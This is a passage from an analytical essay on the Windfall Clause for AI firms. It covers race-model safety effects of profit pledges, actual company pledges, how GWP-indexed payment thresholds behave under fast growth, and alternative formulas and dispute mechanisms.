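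If both firms pledge 50% and have donation enmity of 0.4, a firm's own safe win is worth 0.8, because it keeps half the prize and values the other half at 60%. A rival's safe win is worth 0.4 to the loser, because the rival donates half to causes that the loser also values. Winning matters less than before, so the second firm is less tempted to cut corners. It is indifferent when 0.8 × (s − 0.25) equals 0.4 × s, which gives a safety level of 0.5.

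| | No Clause | 50% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.0625 | 0.2 |

The winner gives away half of its prize and still comes out ahead, because it is much likelier to have a prize at all.

Bova and colleagues make the Clause binding only if every competitor signs. A firm then risks nothing by signing first, since it is released if any other firm refuses. This also answers the worry that investors would choose an unbound rival, because none would remain. But any one firm can block the whole agreement, and the leading firm may want to.

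Signing does not benefit the leader in several situations. If its lead is at least as large as its enmity, it can already be fully safe, and the Clause only costs it money. Signing can also leave the leader worse off when its lead is slightly smaller than its enmity. With a lead of 0.7 in the example above, safety is already 0.875. The 50% pledge would raise it to 1 but reduce the leader's payoff from 0.875 to 0.8.

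The leader also loses if it places too little value on the donations. With the original lead of 0.25 and donation enmity of 0.8, the same pledge raises safety only to 0.375 and cuts the leader's payoff from 0.3125 to 0.225. No pledge of any size would benefit this leader if donation enmity were above about 0.76. Shareholders who cared only about their own returns would have a donation enmity of 1, and the Clause would then not raise safety.

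Firms are easier to persuade to sign before they know their position in the race. In a typical case with two firms and enmity of 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from signing before capabilities are known, even if they pledge the entire prize, provided donation enmity is no higher than 0.4. More competitors make the race more dangerous and widen the range of clauses worth signing. They also find that early signers rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would often prefer a smaller pledge.

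In the model, firms pledge a flat share of the prize, with no brackets tied to GWP. The sample function takes much less than 50% from most windfalls. If firms pledged 9.8%, the sample function's average rate in the $5 trillion case, safety in the worked example would rise only from 0.3125 to 0.333. The model therefore supports a much larger pledge than the sample function requires, and does so only for firms that believe they are in a dangerous race and can get every rival to sign.

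### What firms have promised instead

Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity. None appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues point to some older commitments that come close. In the 1960s and 1970s, an informal "5 percent club" of leading American firms gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. Before its 2004 stock market listing, Google announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it did so the next year.

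OpenAI came closest to a promise that took effect only at extreme profits. It used to cap each investor's profit and send any excess to its nonprofit, which worked like a 100% marginal rate above the cap. Because the cap was part of the company's own structure, OpenAI could drop it in 2025 more easily than it could have left a contract with an outside recipient, which would have required the recipient's consent.

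Anthropic announced a pledge of shares in October 2026, shortly before its own listing. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), 5% of its shares would go to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If each increase is measured from the baseline, a tenfold rise in value could add 36% of the shares. If each is measured from the previous step, the same rise could add only 10%. The pledge can therefore grow with the company, as the sample function's rates do, but the board decides whether it does, and the pledge has no link to GWP.

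Anthropic estimates that its stock commitment and the pledges from its founders and employees total roughly 20% of its shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

At a 21% tax rate, the pledge of 5% of a company's shares corresponds to about 4% of its pre-tax profit, because shareholders have a claim on what remains after tax. The shares also have value before the company earns any profit. By comparison, the sample function's average rate reaches 5% of pre-tax profit only when profits are about 1.27% of GWP, or $1.5 trillion at 2025 values.

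Anthropic's accounts show how far cash flow and accounting profit can diverge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but an accounting loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because the company had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares as its share price rose. Under a clause based on pre-tax income, a loss like this could cancel a payment while the company was becoming more valuable, so the contract would have to exclude such revaluations.

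Shares also have to be turned into cash before most recipients can use them. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, says donations could come from selling shares or perhaps, in time, from dividends. Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by 20 November 2026, when they closed at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The fund could therefore sell shares in the market, but how much it raised would depend on the price that day.

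The fund is also a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives them away. Under the Windfall Clause, the recipient would be a separate party to the contract and could sue for payment.

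## Adjusting the obligation for uncertain growth

O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds as shares of GWP instead of fixed dollar amounts partly because a windfall is relative to the size of the economy. They also had a reason specific to AI. A breakthrough that produced a windfall might also make the whole economy grow unusually fast, and a measure based on absolute profits would not directly account for that.

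Yet the $268 trillion GWP forecast in their 2060 example may not include such growth. They acknowledge this in a footnote but assume, for ease of illustration, that the forecast holds. The size of the obligation depends heavily on that assumption. The next table keeps the profit at $5 trillion and applies the sample function to half and double the forecast GWP.

| GWP | Profit as a share of GWP | Owed | Average rate |
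|---|---|---|---|
| $134 trillion | 3.7% | $744.06 billion | 14.9% |
| $268 trillion | 1.9% | $488.12 billion | 9.8% |
| $536 trillion | 0.9% | $44.64 billion | 0.9% |

If GWP is double the forecast, the payment falls by 91%, because the firm drops out of the 20% bracket. But if the firm's profits double too, to $10 trillion, it owes $976.24 billion, twice the original sum.

Whether a firm's payment rises with growth depends on how much of that growth the firm captures. In the 20% bracket, a firm owes 20% of its profits minus 0.191% of GWP, so its payment rises if it keeps more than 0.955% of the added output as profit, or just under a penny per dollar. When GWP doubles from $268 trillion, the firm needs another $2.56 trillion in profit to owe as much as before. A firm whose AI drove the boom might well earn that much, but one that lost its lead and saw rivals and customers take most of the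 later gains might end up owing less.

The cost of signing is uncertain for the same reason. The earlier estimate of $1.08 billion, for a 1% chance of the windfall, is based on a payment that stays constant after 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the cost depends on how GWP rises relative to the firm's profits, but consider any projection too speculative. If GWP and profits both grew by 3% a year after 2060, the cost would be about $1.54 billion. If GWP grew at that rate but profits stayed at $5 trillion, the firm would leave the 20% bracket after about 21 years and the cost would be about $710 million.

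### What the money is for

Whether the payment *should* fall when GWP outgrows the firm depends on the purpose of the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worry, among other things, that immense wealth would give a few shareholders too much cultural and political power, possibly for a long time. Because this kind of power is relative, a profit of $5 trillion gives a firm's owners less of it in a $536 trillion economy than in one half the size. This worry is therefore a reason to tie the threshold to GWP.

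They also want the Clause to act as "unemployability insurance" for people whose work AI takes over. Its cost depends on how many people need help and how much each needs. Food and housing for a given number of people, or enough money to lift them above a fixed poverty line, may cost much the same in real terms however rich everyone else becomes. If this is the aim, a threshold fixed in real dollars makes more sense. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. Under the sample function, a firm with steady profits would then pay 91% less while many more people needed support. Two of the six criteria conflict here, because scale-sensitivity lowers the payment while adequacy requires it to match the size of the problem.

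The cost of support would probably rise somewhat with GWP, because people judge a decent income partly by what others have, and care and teaching become more expensive as wages in those jobs rise. Very fast growth could also give governments much more tax revenue to support workers whom AI harms, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). But national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, so the case for a fixed real amount is strongest for people in countries that lose jobs to AI but cannot tax the firms that profit.

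### How fast the economy might grow

Official forecasts show little acceleration. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people and firms use it more widely and intensively than they do now.

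Economists' models vary far more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise US output by only 1.5% by 2035. At the other extreme, it describes models in which AI automates research as well as production, so that growth leads to faster growth. It also cites a 2024 review that put the chance of "explosive" growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

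Karger and colleagues' own survey, which closed in February 2026, found expectations near the low end. The median respondent among economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and the public expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with official long-run projections of about 1.7%. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. The economists were very unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7%, and gave such rapid AI progress only a 14% chance.

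The experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. A signatory would therefore need more than better forecasts of AI progress to predict GWP.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths for the United States to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The first three rows of the table follow from the paper's assumptions, and the rest are results.

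| US economy in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, income from capital is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total pay is only 0.5% higher.

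Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the extreme scenario at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026. He said AI could raise US output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). The scenario's figures imply output of about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI would account for roughly $11 trillion of the increase.

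These scenarios cover only one country. If the United States had the extreme boom and the rest of the world had none, GWP would be only about 8% higher than without AI. The thresholds would barely rise, so an American firm that profited from the boom would owe much more. The scenarios also can't be used to estimate any one firm's profits, because the model assumes competitive markets in which each task sells at cost. The payment depends on the ratio of a firm's profits to GWP, and even a perfect growth forecast would give only the GWP.

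Differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output over a decade. Output grows by a factor of 1.34 at 3% a year and 13.8 at 30%. The next table starts from 2025's GWP of $118.2 trillion and uses constant 2025 dollars. The 30% rate, about twice that of the extreme scenario, represents explosive growth.

| Growth for ten years | GWP | 1% threshold | Owed on a $5 trillion profit |
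|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $159 trillion | $1.59 trillion | $697 billion |
| 15% a year | $478 trillion | $4.78 trillion | $87 billion |
| 30% a year | $1,630 trillion | $16.3 trillion | $34 billion |

### Measuring output in a boom

The IMF revision described earlier would change the payment of a firm in the 20% bracket by only $1.9 billion. Delays in GWP figures matter more, especially when growth is fast. Suppose the contract uses the previous year's GWP because the current figure is not ready. A firm with profits of $5 trillion and a true GWP of $268 trillion would overpay by $15 billion if the economy were growing at 3%, and by $118 billion at 30%. The simplest solution is a provisional payment, which the two sides correct once the final figure comes out.

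Falling prices create a different problem. A general rise or fall in prices has little effect on the obligation, because it changes profits and GWP in the same proportion. This is an advantage over a fixed real threshold, which needs a price index. But AI may make some kinds of work much cheaper than everything else. In Korinek and colleagues' model, if the cost of a task falls to a quarter of its old level relative to other prices, people spend only half as large a share of their income on it. An AI firm could therefore do more of the world's work while receiving less of the world's income, and owe less as a result. (This depends on how readily people substitute one task for another. Korinek and colleagues assume that they do so only to a limited extent, but some estimates are high enough to reverse the effect.)

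GWP also excludes much of the benefit people get from AI at home. If an AI model tutors a child for free, the family is better off, but GWP may not rise. Korinek and colleagues leave such benefits out of their scenarios because they fall largely outside GDP. Because GWP omits them, the thresholds are lower than they would be under a fuller measure of output, and a firm with a given profit owes more.

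### Formulas that follow GWP less closely

One remedy is partial indexation, in which the thresholds follow only part of any unexpected growth. The contract could include a forecast of GWP and base the thresholds on the square root of the product of forecast and actual GWP. If actual GWP were double the forecast, the thresholds would be 41% higher than if the forecast had been correct, instead of 100% higher.

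Another option is to keep the sample function but add a minimum payment based on real profits. The firm would owe the amount set by the sample function or 10% of its real profits above $2.68 trillion, whichever was larger. That threshold is 1% of the forecast GWP of $268 trillion. Neither this formula nor the square-root rule is in the 2020 report, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Actual GWP and profit | Sample function | Partial indexation | Sample function with minimum |
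|---|---|---|---|
| $134 trillion, $5 trillion | $744 billion | $638 billion | $744 billion |
| $268 trillion, $5 trillion | $488 billion | $488 billion | $488 billion |
| $536 trillion, $5 trillion | $45 billion | $276 billion | $232 billion |
| $536 trillion, $10 trillion | $976 billion | $1,276 billion | $976 billion |

Both formulas prevent the payment from falling sharply when GWP doubles and profits do not. The minimum does this without changing the other three cases. Partial indexation also raises the bill of a firm that has grown in line with the economy, and lowers it when the economy does worse than forecast. The minimum therefore seems the better choice, at least if growth stays within a factor of two of the forecast.

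In an explosive boom, both formulas would reach firms that nobody meant to cover. Suppose the contract assumes 3% annual growth for ten years and the economy grows at 30%. Under partial indexation, a firm would enter the 50% bracket when its profits reached about 3.1% of GWP, instead of 10%. Under the minimum, a firm would start to owe 10% of its additional profits at slightly less than 0.1% of GWP, where it would owe nothing under the sample function. Both formulas also need a reliable price index, which would be hard to construct while AI was changing prices quickly.

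Another addition to the 2020 design is averaging over several years, which reduces the effect of temporary problems such as currency swings and data revisions. The contract should average the firm's *share* of GWP and apply the result to current GWP. If it averaged only GWP, the thresholds would lag behind the economy. With a three-year average, the lag would be about 3% at 3% annual growth and 21% at 30% growth. Averaging cannot correct a lasting gap between the economy's growth and the firm's.

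If a firm paid in shares, whose value rises and falls with its own, no one would need to calculate a dollar amount, but the contract would still need a threshold for handing the shares over.

### Leaving some decisions until later

The contract could instead require the parties to review the thresholds at set times. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), a guide to contracts that must survive great changes, discusses such renegotiation clauses, which are common in international investment. Applying them to the Clause's thresholds extends his work. A review lets the parties use information that nobody had at signing, but they may fail to agree, and some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate does not require the parties to reach an agreement.

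A bigger difficulty is that the firm's bargaining power may grow after it signs. At signing, it may want the goodwill and have little to lose. By the time of a review, it could be one of the richest companies in history, with a strong reason to hold out for lower payments. O'Keefe suggests that a contract can offset such a shift by making the stronger party pay heavily if talks fail. Here, the firm could owe the largest amount under any of the competing formulas until it reached an agreement with the recipient.

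Fixed review dates may also come too late. At 30% annual growth, GWP would grow to 3.7 times its initial size between five-year reviews. Requiring a review whenever GWP differed from the forecast by more than 25% would allow earlier adjustments.

A third party could decide if the two sides could not. O'Keefe and colleagues propose an independent body to judge whether a tax should replace the Clause, and the contract could give a similar body power over the thresholds. *Stable Agreements* describes three possible arrangements:

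- *Expert determination*: a specialist makes a binding decision, usually faster and more cheaply than a court but with little chance of appeal. This would suit a narrow question, such as which GWP figure to use. The contract should name an organisation to appoint the expert, since any individual it named now might have died or acquired a conflict of interest by then.
- *A dispute board*: a panel, typically of three neutral experts, follows the agreement from the start. Its members would know the contract well, but the parties might have to pay them for decades before any large sum fell due.
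- *Arbitration*: a tribunal makes a final decision under rules that the parties choose. International treaty supports the enforcement of its awards, which matters when the losing side is a very powerful company.

All three make it harder for a firm to tell its investors what it has promised. The contract would also need a reasonably definite standard for the decision. Limiting the third party's power would help, but very large sums would still depend on its decision. If GWP doubled to $536 trillion while the firm's profits stayed at $5 trillion, a panel that could only halve the thresholds or leave them unchanged would decide whether the firm paid $45 billion or $488 billion a year.
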